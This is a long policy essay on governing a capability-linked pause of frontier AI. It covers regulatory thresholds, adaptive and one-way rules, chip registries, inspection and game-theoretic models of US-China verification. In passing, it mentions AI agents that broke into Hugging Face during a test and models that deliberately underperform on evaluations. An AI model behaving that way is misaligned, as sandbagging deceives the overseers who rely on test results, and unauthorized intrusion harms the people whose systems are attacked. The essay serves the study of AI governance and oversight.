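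AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. As the headline indicates, the administration suspected the companies of trying to keep out competitors. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether existing law could recognize genuine, narrow safety cooperation or whether such cooperation needed special protection.

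Instead of seeking a broad antitrust exemption, companies can describe a planned agreement to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object. The department might be less likely to object to a public agreement that covered one capability threshold, expired on a fixed date and didn't involve prices. Even if the department didn't object, customers or competitors could still sue.

A limit set by law avoids most of the problem, because each company can obey it without an agreement with the others. Companies are generally free to lobby together for such a law. Developers that want a common limit therefore have a practical reason to support legislation, and others can judge their sincerity by whether they do.

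### Whether the rules would protect the leading companies

Some critics of legislation suspect that the largest companies would write it to suit themselves. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) argues that large firms can absorb the cost of compliance and influence common standards more easily than new competitors can. An audit that cost $5 million a year would take 5 percent of revenue at a company with annual revenue of $100 million, but only 0.01 percent at one with $50 billion.

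Lawmakers can reduce this problem by exempting small companies. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Amodei likewise says the regulation he supports falls entirely or disproportionately on frontier companies.

Hot Air reproduces a complaint about draft legislation Anthropic circulated in Congress, which applied to models trained with 10^25 operations. The complaint puts today's frontier models at about 10^27. That figure is hard to reconcile with Sam McCandlish's statement that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. If he is right, a threshold of 10^26 would miss some important models. A threshold of 10^25 combined with a revenue test would cover them without applying to small companies.

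The column also alleges that outside evaluators have such close financial and personal ties to Anthropic that mandatory evaluation would give Anthropic's associates power over its competitors. Much of this is personal attack, and METR doesn't accept payment for its assessments. But it is reasonable to worry about relying on a small group of people with similar views. Licensing evaluators from different backgrounds would make it harder for any company to benefit from such ties.

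A rule's effect on competition depends on the kind of rule. An expensive license protects established companies from newcomers, whereas a cap on capability stops the leader and lets others catch up. A company that expected to fall behind might therefore want a cap for selfish reasons. That would be a reason to examine the threshold it chose, but the cap could still reduce the danger.

### Officials who misuse the power to halt

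Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, calls the regulator the single point of failure in Amodei's plan. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) relays his objection that Amodei writes at length about keeping AI under control but never explains who would control the officials who could shut it down. An official might halt a company that had criticized the president, or delay one company's model to help a rival.

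The more the decision depends on judgment, the easier it is to hide such a motive. A ceiling on assessed risk is vulnerable for this reason, as Lifland and colleagues concede. A published capability threshold is harder to abuse, and a company could ask a court to check whether the agency had followed it. The agency should also have to publish its reasons, with secret details removed.

Another protection is to have two bodies judge each model. Suppose an agency and an independent panel each recognize 80 percent of dangerous models, wrongly object to 10 percent of safe ones, and make their mistakes independently of each other. If either can order a halt, they miss 4 percent of dangerous models and stop 19 percent of safe ones. If both must agree, they stop only 1 percent of safe models but miss 36 percent of dangerous ones.

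The law could let either body order a two-week halt but require both to extend it. This would allow a quick response to a real danger and give the company time to reply before a longer halt began. A malicious official acting alone could still halt a company's work for two weeks, so the law would also have to stop that official from repeating the order.

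## Revising the rules as the technology changes

A legislature can decide who may order a halt and for how long, but the threshold that permits one will go out of date. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) points out that by January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had a state-of-the-art reasoning model. DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the underlying base model. That figure leaves out earlier experiments, but SB 1047 would still have risked missing some of the best models within months. Changing the threshold would have taken a new bill.

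### Preparing for several futures

Anticipatory governance means preparing to manage a technology before anyone knows how it will turn out. Researchers first developed the idea for nanotechnology. David Guston, a political scientist at Arizona State University, defines it in *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014) as a capacity spread widely through society to manage new technologies "while such management is still possible". The approach has three parts: foresight, public engagement, and integration, which means bringing social questions into the research itself.

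Foresight here means preparing for several possible futures rather than predicting one. For example, a scenario planner asks what a regulator would need if AI fully automated its own research in 2027, in 2035 or never, and looks for steps that would help in all three cases. *Researching the future*, a paper on human genome editing, likewise uses scenarios to think through what might happen, not to predict what will.

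Guston (2012), in *The Pumpkin or the Tiger?*, illustrates the difference with two chemists. In January 1945, a few months before the first atomic bomb exploded, a caller asked a BBC radio panel about practical uses of the theory of relativity. Michael Polanyi, one of the panelists, couldn't think of any. He later argued that nobody can steer science because nobody can predict it. But Frederick Soddy, who had helped discover how one element turns into another, was worried about atomic warfare by 1915, although he didn't know how anyone would release the energy.

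Guston credits Soddy with considering several outcomes and discussing them in public while the science was still uncertain, though he doesn't claim that Soddy predicted the bomb. But Soddy persuaded very few people. Foresight achieves little if nobody has to act on it, and an if-then commitment creates that duty.

Winter and Bullock reject anticipatory governance because they think it relies on regulators' predictions, which have usually been bad. Their example is a 1992 American law on home audio taping, which the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete. This is a good objection to writing detailed rules for one expected future, but Guston's definition of anticipatory governance doesn't require such rules. His definition would also cover Winter and Bullock's own proposal to build up the government's expertise and information now in case it needs to regulate later.

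Adaptive regulation means changing a rule as evidence comes in. Suppose a regulator requires safeguards for any model that lets half of novices complete the main laboratory steps in making a virus. The rule is anticipatory if the regulator writes it before such a model exists, and adaptive if the regulator later lowers the figure to 30 percent because intelligence agencies have found more would-be attackers than expected. A pause rule needs to be both, since regulators must act early and will get some of the numbers wrong.

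### Five ways to keep a rule current

A **scheduled review** takes place whether or not anything has gone wrong, so nobody has to admit a failure to start one. If time horizons double every four months, they grow 1.7-fold between quarterly reviews and 2.8-fold between half-yearly ones. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, calls for a full evaluation by August 2029 and every four years after that, and over four years time horizons would grow about 4,000-fold at the same rate.

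A **review set off by an event** can happen sooner than a scheduled one, for example after a serious incident, an unexpected jump in test scores or a new training method. Everyone would notice a breach like the one at Hugging Face, but perhaps only the developer would know about a training method that made an agreed measure useless, so the rule must require developers to report such changes. A regulator can also hold a review every three months or after a listed event, whichever comes first.

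An **amendable threshold** is one that an agency can change without a new law. One example is the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations, which Article 51 requires the European Commission to amend when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because algorithms or hardware have become more efficient. The Commission consults national experts and adopts the change. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend this to six. That is fast for legislation, but if capabilities double every four months, models could become 1.7 to 2.8 times as capable during the objection period.

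"The state of the art" could justify either lowering or raising the threshold. If training efficiency triples every year, the Commission would have to lower the threshold to about 1.1 × 10^24 after two years to keep covering equally capable models. If the purpose is to cover only the leading models, the Commission might instead raise it as developers use more computation, and a company that wanted fewer duties could reasonably argue for doing so.

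Other parts of the Act can change only through new legislation. Winter and Bullock note that the Act regulates models rather than the companies that make them, so it is often unclear when a modified model counts as a new one. In the United States, the Supreme Court has limited how much authority Congress can give to agencies. Congress could reduce the resulting legal risk by setting a range in the statute, such as 10^24 to 10^26 operations, and letting the agency choose a number within it.

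A **sunset clause** makes a rule expire on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. This forces a decision, but the outcome may have little to do with whether the rule worked. The American ban on assault weapons lapsed in 2004 because Congress didn't renew it. In 2006, Congress made 14 of the 16 Patriot Act surveillance powers that were due to expire permanent. A pause rule with a sunset clause would give companies a reason to wait for the deadline and lobby for deadlock. Lawmakers could weaken that incentive by letting the power to order a pause expire while keeping the duties to test and report.

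Finally, a legislature can create a **power that officials may use only after a trigger is met**. Amodei's proposal for an agency that blocks models that lack adequate safeguards works this way. Creating the power early helps because Congress may be unable to act quickly in an emergency. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 votes it needs in the Senate after the November 2026 elections. But overriding a presidential veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, which he thinks would be hard to get without weakening the bill.

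Winter and Bullock support conditional rules of this kind, but they focus mostly on preparation that doesn't restrict anyone: reporting, audits, whistleblower protection and hiring. They say an earlier federal reporting proposal would have required about five companies to send an email every few months. They deliberately leave out a broad expansion of emergency powers. In their view, the government has already misused powers meant for use against foreign adversaries and in wartime to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation.

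One serious concern is that regulators who are given a new power will find too many reasons to use it. One answer is that elected officials can supervise the agencies, and that a power to collect information gives officials little to abuse. The second point doesn't apply to a power to stop training, so that power needs a narrow, published trigger.

### A six-layer design for public institutions

Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, combines several of these mechanisms in a framework for ministries, courts and other public bodies. He wants it to remain usable whether AI progress slows, continues at its present rate or accelerates. It has six layers:

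1. **Capability monitoring.** Staff track what models can do, including how long they can work alone and which tools they can use.
2. **Risk tiers.** The institution classifies each use by the type of risk, the sensitivity of the field and whether it can reverse a mistake.
3. **Conditional controls.** Rules written in advance tighten access, add human review or suspend a system when a trigger fires.
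4. **Several safeguards.** Access limits, logs, attack tests and incident reports back one another up.
5. **Changes to the organization.** Managers decide who is accountable, who can override the system and what training staff need.
6. **Regular revision.** Every three or six months, the institution reviews incidents, near misses and model updates.

Suppose a tax authority uses an AI agent to suggest which returns to inspect. A bad suggestion wastes a few hours of an inspector's time. Then the supplier updates the agent so that it can also issue penalties. The monitoring staff notice, and the authority moves the agent to a higher risk tier because a wrongful penalty can ruin a small business. Under a rule written the year before, an official must now approve every penalty, and the agent stops work if more than 1 in 1,000 penalties are wrongful. At the next quarterly review, the authority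 checks whether officials are reading the cases before they approve the penalties.

Xavier acknowledges that he hasn't tested the framework. It governs institutions that use AI, so it could suspend the tax agent but couldn't stop the supplier from training a more capable one. It also lets each institution choose its own triggers and barely specifies who may relax them. An authority under pressure to collect more money could raise its limit to 1 in 100 at the next review.

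### Rules that are easier to tighten than to loosen

A rule that officials or companies can update easily is also easy to weaken. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) still accepts imperfect early rules. Other industries took decades to develop mature ways of managing risk, and he thinks it would be worse to halt AI development for that long or let it continue without rules. He wants companies to publish a safety policy early, find its problems and improve it, as they would with a software product. He suggests that critics should focus less on a lack of rigor and more on how often a company revises its policy and whether it resolves the questions it has listed as open.

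Since he wrote that, Anthropic has revised its policy at least seven times, which is a good record if judged by frequency alone, but one of those revisions removed its pledge to pause. As Rodriguez (2026) notes in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, OpenAI's 2025 framework already allows the company to loosen its requirements if a rival goes first. Critics therefore need to track whether each revision makes a policy stricter or weaker, as well as how often the policy is revised.

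Small changes can also add up. If each of eight revisions allows 10 percent more risk than the one before, the last version allows more than twice as much as the original (1.1^8 ≈ 2.1), although no single change looks alarming. Reviewers should compare each new version with the original policy as well as with the previous one.

Under a one-way rule, a developer or regulator can tighten a standard immediately but needs outside approval to loosen it. The AI Act has a mild version of this. Once the Commission has designated a model as posing systemic risk, the developer must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment, and must give new reasons for the request.

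Some American environmental laws limit regulators' ability to weaken standards. The Department of Energy can raise the minimum efficiency of household appliances but can't lower it. The Clean Water Act bars regulators from renewing certain pollution permits on weaker terms, with exceptions that include technical mistakes and new information, though a revised test method doesn't count as new information. A similar restriction on test changes would be useful for AI, because a developer could otherwise weaken a rule by switching to a much easier test, even while raising the passing score.

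But a rule that can never loosen will tend to become too strict, because every estimate contains some error. Suppose the dangerous level is a time horizon of 100 hours, and each year's study gives an estimate that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 80 and 120. A rule that only tightens would set the limit at the lowest estimate so far, which after five studies is about 87 hours on average. A developer allowed to choose the study would pick the highest estimate, about 113 hours on average. The average of all five estimates would typically be within about 5 hours of the true level.

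It should be possible to loosen a threshold, but the decision should depend on all the evidence about the danger it guards against. A developer might have to publish its proposal, wait 60 days and convince an outside reviewer that the danger is smaller than people thought. Evidence that rivals are moving faster wouldn't count, and the developer couldn't loosen a threshold that one of its models had just reached.

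A company that knows it can't easily loosen its commitments later will promise less at the start. That would undermine Karnofsky's plan, which depends on companies publishing ambitious first drafts. One compromise is to let a company revise a new commitment freely for a year and restrict loosening after that. Another is to set the minimum by law, so that the company doesn't choose its own starting point.

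### The case for resilience

Every mechanism so far assumes that regulators might someday need to restrict AI development. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that regulators should prepare mainly for that. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society but took decades to spread. They expect people and organizations to stay in control and regard catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk, one that further research might show to be zero.

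Narayanan and Kapoor argue that policymakers can't simply compromise between the view that AI is a normal technology and the fear of an uncontrollable superintelligence. Controlling a superintelligence might require limiting development to a few closely watched developers. But if AI is a normal technology, the main dangers come from people and companies that use it to gain power, and concentrating it in a few hands would make those dangers worse. Narayanan and Kapoor also reject basing policy on the estimated probability of catastrophe, because forecasters have no comparable past events to learn from and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

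One proposal is to reduce uncertainty by funding research on how criminals actually use AI and by monitoring failures. The proposal also includes building resilience, which is society's capacity to absorb a shock and recover. A hospital that can restore its records after a cyberattack is better protected whether the attacker used a frontier model, an old open model or no AI at all.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's May 2026 paper *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that restrictions on AI companies need more justification if they act on anticipated harm, burden people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypass normal government procedures. As a warning, it describes how the US government tried to restrict encryption software because criminals might use it. The government eventually gave up, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

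How these criteria apply to a capability-linked pause depends on the danger and on the pause's legal basis. The pause is always a response to anticipated harm. It burdens a developer for what someone else might do if the danger is that a customer will make a weapon, but the developer is directly responsible if the danger is that its own agents will break into other companies. A pause under an emergency order would bypass normal procedures, while one under an ordinary statute wouldn't.

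Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restrictions on a few companies fail once others have the same ability. They estimate that public models are only months behind the frontier. But a delay of a few months could still be useful if hospitals and power companies used the time to make the repairs their systems need. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that early access for defenders can help in this way.

Resilience is a less convincing answer to loss of control. *AI as Normal Technology* relies on organizations to test a system in minor roles before trusting it with important ones. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test, before any customer had trusted them with anything. AI companies can also use a new model in their own research long before it spreads through the wider economy.

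Narayanan and Kapoor concede that governments have neglected resilience. Building it requires many agencies, companies and local bodies to cooperate, and the US government isn't good at organizing that. Restricting a few AI companies is easier, which helps explain why drastic measures are tempting. But the difficulty of building resilience is also a reason not to rely on it alone.

### Low-regret preparation

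In their case for preparing to slow down, Fist and Khan try to avoid choosing between these views. The full report, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), makes 23 recommendations. Each should target serious and irreversible harm, interfere as little as possible with the spread of existing AI, and have few downsides if the danger never arrives. None should put cautious companies or countries at a disadvantage, or create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse. One recommendation is a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI, the federal center that tests AI models.

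If slowing down became necessary, the government would set thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated research. A company that passed one would have incentives to move staff and computing power to customer services, new applications or safety research. Fist and colleagues expect that AI could still improve much faster under this arrangement than it does today. They also think that preparing would help protect against a political backlash, in which a frightened public might demand a cruder measure, such as a ban on data centers.

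The table compares some steps the two sides propose. Both support the first three. Fist and colleagues propose the fourth, and Narayanan and Kapoor propose the last.

| Step | If AI develops like earlier technologies | If automated research greatly speeds up progress |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting and whistleblower protection | Reveals everyday failures and misuse | Provides early evidence that a trigger has fired |
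| More technical experts in government | Improves ordinary regulation | Helps officials judge whether to halt work |
| Better cyber and biological defenses | Reduces existing dangers | Limits some damage, but doesn't keep AI under control |
| More electricity and data centers | Helps more people use AI | Also gives developers more computing power for research |
| Widely available open models | Spreads the benefits and helps defenders | Makes a pause much harder to enforce |

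"Low regret" usually means that a step does little harm if the danger turns out to be small. The last two rows show that policymakers should also ask what happens if the danger is large. Fist and colleagues defend building more American data centers partly because a bigger lead over China would give the United States more time to manage the risks. That works only if the government uses the lead to slow down when necessary, instead of letting companies use the extra computing power to go faster. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their own proposal has an equivalent problem, because open models could make a superintelligence harder to control. They want governments to be ready to change course.

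In *Import AI 468*, Clark (2026) welcomes the recommendations and thinks they would give countries more options. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which had also asked for the option to slow down. Fist and his co-authors are more cautious in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, writing that they aren't certain the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides, especially if the government does it badly.

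In August there was only limited evidence that automation was speeding up AI progress, and Epoch AI's independent measurements showed no recent acceleration. But in November METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the range was 1.3 to 3 times the rate between March 2024 and October 2025, and METR attributed most of the acceleration, with less confidence, to AI's work on AI research. Outsiders can't fully check these findings because Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks that might slow progress.

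Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that faster progress inside one company doesn't mean AI will spread through the economy any faster. But they acknowledge that attackers don't have to wait for AI to spread, and the finding leaves less time to build the defenses they recommend. It also makes low-regret preparation more urgent. Congress could pass a reporting rule in a few months, but hiring experts and building test facilities can take years. If models reach a dangerous level of automated research in 2027, officials will have to use whatever staff, tests and legal powers they have by then to decide whether to halt work.

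## International agreements and how they could be verified

A government that prepares well can halt its own companies but not foreign ones. Companies that don't trust each other to pause can rely on a law that punishes any that cheat. No court can reliably punish the United States or China, so an agreement between them has to give each a reason to comply.

### A game between two states

Suppose two states each decide whether to pause or race. The payoffs are invented.

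| | State B pauses | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| **State A pauses** | 3 each | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **State A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | 1 each |

Like the two companies in the earlier example, each state gets 1 more by racing than by pausing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would each get from a joint pause.

Suppose the states agree to pause, and inspectors catch a cheater with probability *p*. A state that secretly races gains 1 but loses *p* times the penalty on average, so it does better to comply if *p* × penalty is greater than 1. With a penalty of 3, the chance of detection must exceed one third. The other state can impose that penalty without a fine or a military strike if it resumes racing when it discovers the cheating, because the cheater's payoff then falls from 4 to 1.

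The answer depends heavily on what each government thinks it could win. If racing alone were worth 10, cheating would gain 7 and getting caught would cost 9, so inspectors would have to catch 78 percent of cheaters. But a government that expected to lose control of a superintelligence might value racing alone at only 2. It would then prefer to pause as long as the other did, even with no penalty. Trump seems closer to the first view. After meeting Xi Jinping in November, he again said that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). (SI, for "super intelligence", is his administration's name for AI.)

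The game leaves out third countries, the cost of inspection, and the time a state needs to respond. It also assumes that inspectors never accuse an innocent state. If the chance of a false accusation were 2 percent each month, the chance of at least one within three years would be 52 percent, even if every state kept the agreement.

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, solves a fuller version in which states pay for monitoring and must respond in time. With the payoffs he chose for illustration, a 32 percent chance of timely detection is enough to deter cheating. He finds that good monitoring can sustain an agreement, but that a race remains possible even then, because neither state gains by pausing if it expects the other to race.

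### Inspection at the developer

The trigger for a capability-linked pause is what a model can do, which outsiders can't see. They can count chips, measure electricity use and photograph buildings. A satellite image might show a data center's cooling equipment, but not whether the computers inside are answering customers' questions or training a model past a threshold.

The United Nations advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists what states might want to check about each other's AI, including the properties of a training run, test results, safeguards, the uses of a finished model and the amount of computing power. Outsiders have a realistic chance of estimating only the computing power.

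The most direct way to verify an agreement is to send inspectors to the developers. Each state would declare its frontier developers and their data centers. Inspectors would read training records, question employees and examine the equipment, as AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes. At agreed points in training, they would run the tests both states had accepted. A score above the threshold would start the pause, and the inspectors would stay to confirm that the work had stopped.

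AI Frontiers compares hiding an unapproved training run from such inspectors to getting a plane off a runway without air-traffic control noticing. The comparison is plausible for a declared site with inspectors always present, where a large run might stay hidden for only days or weeks. If inspectors came only every three months, a developer could finish a substantial run between visits. Inspectors might never find a run at an undeclared site unless an employee or an intelligence agency exposed it. They would also face the usual difficulties with testing, including models that deliberately do badly.

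Embedded evaluators at American companies do similar work, but these inspectors might report to a rival government. Their findings about a model's dangers could also help that government build a better model. Gan's model includes only the resources that monitoring uses and leaves out this security risk, which other researchers have offered as a reason arms control is rare. One remedy is to run the tests on a sealed computer that shows the other state only whether the score passed the threshold. The other state would still need to know that the developer had tested its best model.

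### Chip registries and compute limits

States could instead limit the hardware a developer needs to reach the threshold. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a "Compute Pause Button". They use training compute as the trigger because it is measurable, whereas tests of dangerous abilities can miss dangers nobody has thought of. Their system would work as follows:

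1. Governments set a limit on the compute in a training run. An expert panel lowers it when a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than earlier models needed.
2. A global registry records advanced chips and follows them from the factory to the buyer. Sellers check who their customers are and verify where the chips are after the sale.
3. Technical locks restrict what the chips can do. For example, a chip might need a license that allows a certain amount of computation and then expires.
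4. Export controls and production quotas limit how many chips anyone can obtain outside the system.
5. Auditors compare supply records and computing logs with the rules, and governments seize illicit chips or fine their owners.

Al Ramiah and colleagues think the technical locks, the tracking and the legal controls depend on one another. They acknowledge that some of the mechanisms aren't ready, especially those that require changes to the chips.

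A registry of chip locations is the most common element in such plans. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals. Seven include a registry and six would track chip production, but only three would inspect chip factories and two would cap production.

Random checks could catch a country that moved registered chips to a secret site. In the earlier example, 25,000 H100 chips took nearly four months to perform 10^26 operations. If a country hid that many of its 5 million registered chips, an inspector who asked to see 100 chips chosen at random would have a 39 percent chance of finding at least one missing. With 500 chips, the chance would be 92 percent.

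These checks can't reveal chips that were never in the registry. Such chips might predate the registry, or a factory might have understated its output. If a country's factories make 5 million chips a year and inspectors can measure output only to within 1 percent, 50,000 chips could go missing undetected each year, twice as many as the secret run needs. Expiring licenses would limit what these chips could do. If each license allowed 30 days of work, the secret cluster could finish only about a quarter of its run before the chips stopped, unless its owners had broken the locks.

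Inspectors could also check how declared chips are used. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes protocols to confirm that chips are running existing models instead of training new ones, and classifiers that scan prompts and outputs for forbidden research. But running a model takes relatively few chips, so the scanning would be reliable only if it covered nearly every relevant cluster. It would also mean reading an enormous number of private conversations.

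Over several years, the biggest problem is that training becomes more efficient. The table shows how many H100 chips a cheater would need to get the same result in four months if efficiency tripled every year. The power figures assume 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment.

| Years after the agreement | Chips needed | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25,000 | 35 megawatts |
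| 1 | 8,300 | 12 megawatts |
| 2 | 2,800 | 3.9 megawatts |
| 4 | 310 | 0.4 megawatts |

An expert panel could lower the legal limit every year, but that wouldn't make a 310-chip cluster easier to find. An agreement based only on counting chips would therefore work for a few years if efficiency kept improving at this rate, and longer if it improved more slowly.

### The hardwired pause

In October 2026, three professors at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in Mint, an Indian newspaper, that a pause on frontier training could last a decade or more. They belong to a group that proposes a "hardwired pause", which would stop production of chips that can train frontier models.

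States would first count existing training chips. Factories would then stop making more of them, which governments could enforce through a few suppliers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, and shipping one takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. ASML buys its mirrors from a single German company, Zeiss.

Factories could still make chips that run approved models but can't practically train new ones. In some designs, the circuits contain an approved model's architecture and weights. Such chips already exist, but few customers want them because new models soon make them obsolete, a disadvantage that a pause would remove. As the new chips came into use, owners would retire the old ones. Researchers could still use some training chips for declared, transparent work in internationally governed "scientific preserves".

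This would take time. If owners retired a fifth of the original chips each year, two fifths would still be in use after three years. The hardwired pause would therefore need a chip registry and inspections at first. It would also be slow to reverse, because factories would have to start making training chips again. That would discourage cheating, but it makes hardwiring better suited to a long pause than to one whose release condition a developer might meet in a few months.

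The three professors accept that inspectors may never detect someone training a small model on a single computer. They estimate that going well beyond a model like Astra would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, while the cheater pretended to use them for something else. A stockpile that size should be hard to hide, but they acknowledge that their estimate of a decade depends on training efficiency.

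Suppose the cheater needs 300,000 chips at first. If efficiency triples every year, about five would be enough after ten years. Efficiency would probably improve more slowly during a pause, because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments. If it improved by 50% a year, the cheater would need about 5,200 chips after ten years. Nobody has measured the rate under such a pause, so a decade is an optimistic estimate.

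An approved model might also be good enough at research to find more efficient training methods. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) notes that authorities may need to restrict the use of models as well as their training, partly to prevent uncontrolled automated research. Approving a model for permanent use would therefore require great care. Correcting a fault in weights built into a chip would mean replacing the chip. Companies whose models won approval might also become monopolists, as the three professors warn.

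### How long a state would have to respond

Detecting a secret program helps only if the other state still has time to act. Gan calculates this time with a model in which one country is six months ahead when both pause. If the country behind starts a secret program on the first day of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up with the leader. The leader must discover the program and restart its own before then.

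In Gan's example, both countries double their computing power every six months during the pause. A secret program that begins later starts from the same capability but has more chips, so it catches up sooner.

| Months into the pause | Time for the follower to catch up | Longest average detection time that still deters cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 31 months |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months |
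| 18 | 7.1 months | 19 months |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months |

A 32 percent chance of being caught in time is enough to deter cheating, so inspectors can take longer on average to detect a secret program than a state would need to catch up. But a state that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. To keep the chance of success below 10 percent at the start of the pause, inspectors would have to detect a secret program in about five months on average.

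Faster detection costs more, and in Gan's example the agreement stops being worth the expense to the two states after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to nearly 32 months. Requiring the follower to match the leader's safety research extends it to more than 25 months, because a safer pause is worth more to both sides. A more even race makes agreement harder. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and at the original monitoring cost the states would never agree to pause.

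These results are a challenge for Plan A, from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* scenario. In that plan, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They pause frontier development in 2035, when models match top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, each country declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centers, training happens only in audited clusters, and researchers work openly.

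Gan's dates come from invented payoffs and costs, so they don't show that a five-year pause would fail. More generally, he finds that two countries can stay the same distance apart in capability while each has less and less time to respond to the other. A pause agreement should therefore limit the growth of computing power as well as the training of models. The hardwired pause would do this for training chips, although better training methods would still shorten the time each country has to respond.

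### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Clark and Favaro point out that training runs are easier to conceal than missile silos, which is a serious weakness in the nuclear comparison. Satellites can count silos because they stay in one place and have an obvious purpose. A training run happens inside a building that may be used for ordinary commercial work the next day, and afterward someone can copy the model and take it elsewhere.

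Nuclear inspectors monitor how countries make weapons material as well as missile silos, and AI chips resemble that material more than a training run resembles a silo. Chips are physical objects made in a few factories, and a large training run needs many of them. But data centers are much more common than uranium enrichment plants, and businesses depend on them every day, so inspecting them would be much more intrusive.

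A more useful comparison is with breakout time, the time a country would need to make enough material for a nuclear bomb if it abandoned its commitments. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran aimed to keep this above a year. *AI breakout time*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies the idea to a pause. It argues that a cheater needs less time to get from the pause threshold to a dangerous model when the threshold is higher, because better models speed up the research that produces their successors.

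In Gan's model, for example, AI progressing at full speed takes 18 months to go from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. It covers the first half of the capability scale in about 15 months and the second half in about three. Someone who cheated on a pause at the start would therefore need 18 months to reach the end, but someone who cheated on a pause at the halfway point would need only about three. If inspectors need six months to find a secret program, the international threshold has to be well below the halfway point, even if a national regulator could safely wait longer.

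The biggest difference from nuclear weapons is that the computing power needed to reach a given AI capability keeps falling, as if the uranium needed for a bomb fell by two thirds every year. A country that discovers a rival's secret nuclear program can also usually rely on its own or its allies' weapons to deter an attack, but it may have no comparable protection against a rival's superintelligence. Nuclear agreements are therefore good evidence that hostile states can accept inspections, but weaker evidence that inspections would work for AI.

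### Talks between the United States and China

*Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 letter from employees of frontier companies, asked for international coordination to pace automated AI research. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, then urged the two governments to use their September summit to give control of AI more time to catch up with its abilities.

The talks have so far produced channels for discussion and broad principles. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) cites China's commerce ministry as saying that the first AI dialogue took place during trade negotiations in September. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that at the summit, which ended on September 25, Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue in November and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

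In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). This could help prepare for a capability-linked agreement, since a shared trigger would require both countries to test models in the same way.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. They agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The next day Trump announced that they would also establish "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what the guardrails would be or when the countries would negotiate them.

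None of these announcements includes a capability threshold, inspections or a duty to pause. The incident channel comes closest to an if-then commitment. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo suggests that one trigger could be an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to computers in either country. Each government would first have to require its companies to report serious incidents, and then the two would have to agree on when to notify each other.

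Such a rule would be much easier to agree on than a pause, and it would give officials practice in setting a joint threshold. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. China is near enough to the American frontier to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder.

### China's position and the role of middle powers

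Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should "prevent security risks associated with AI and ensure that AI remains under human control", according to a Xinhua report quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry said after the September summit that all parties could "strengthen exchanges, discuss in-depth and seek consensus". These statements leave room for an agreement but don't commit China to a limit on development.

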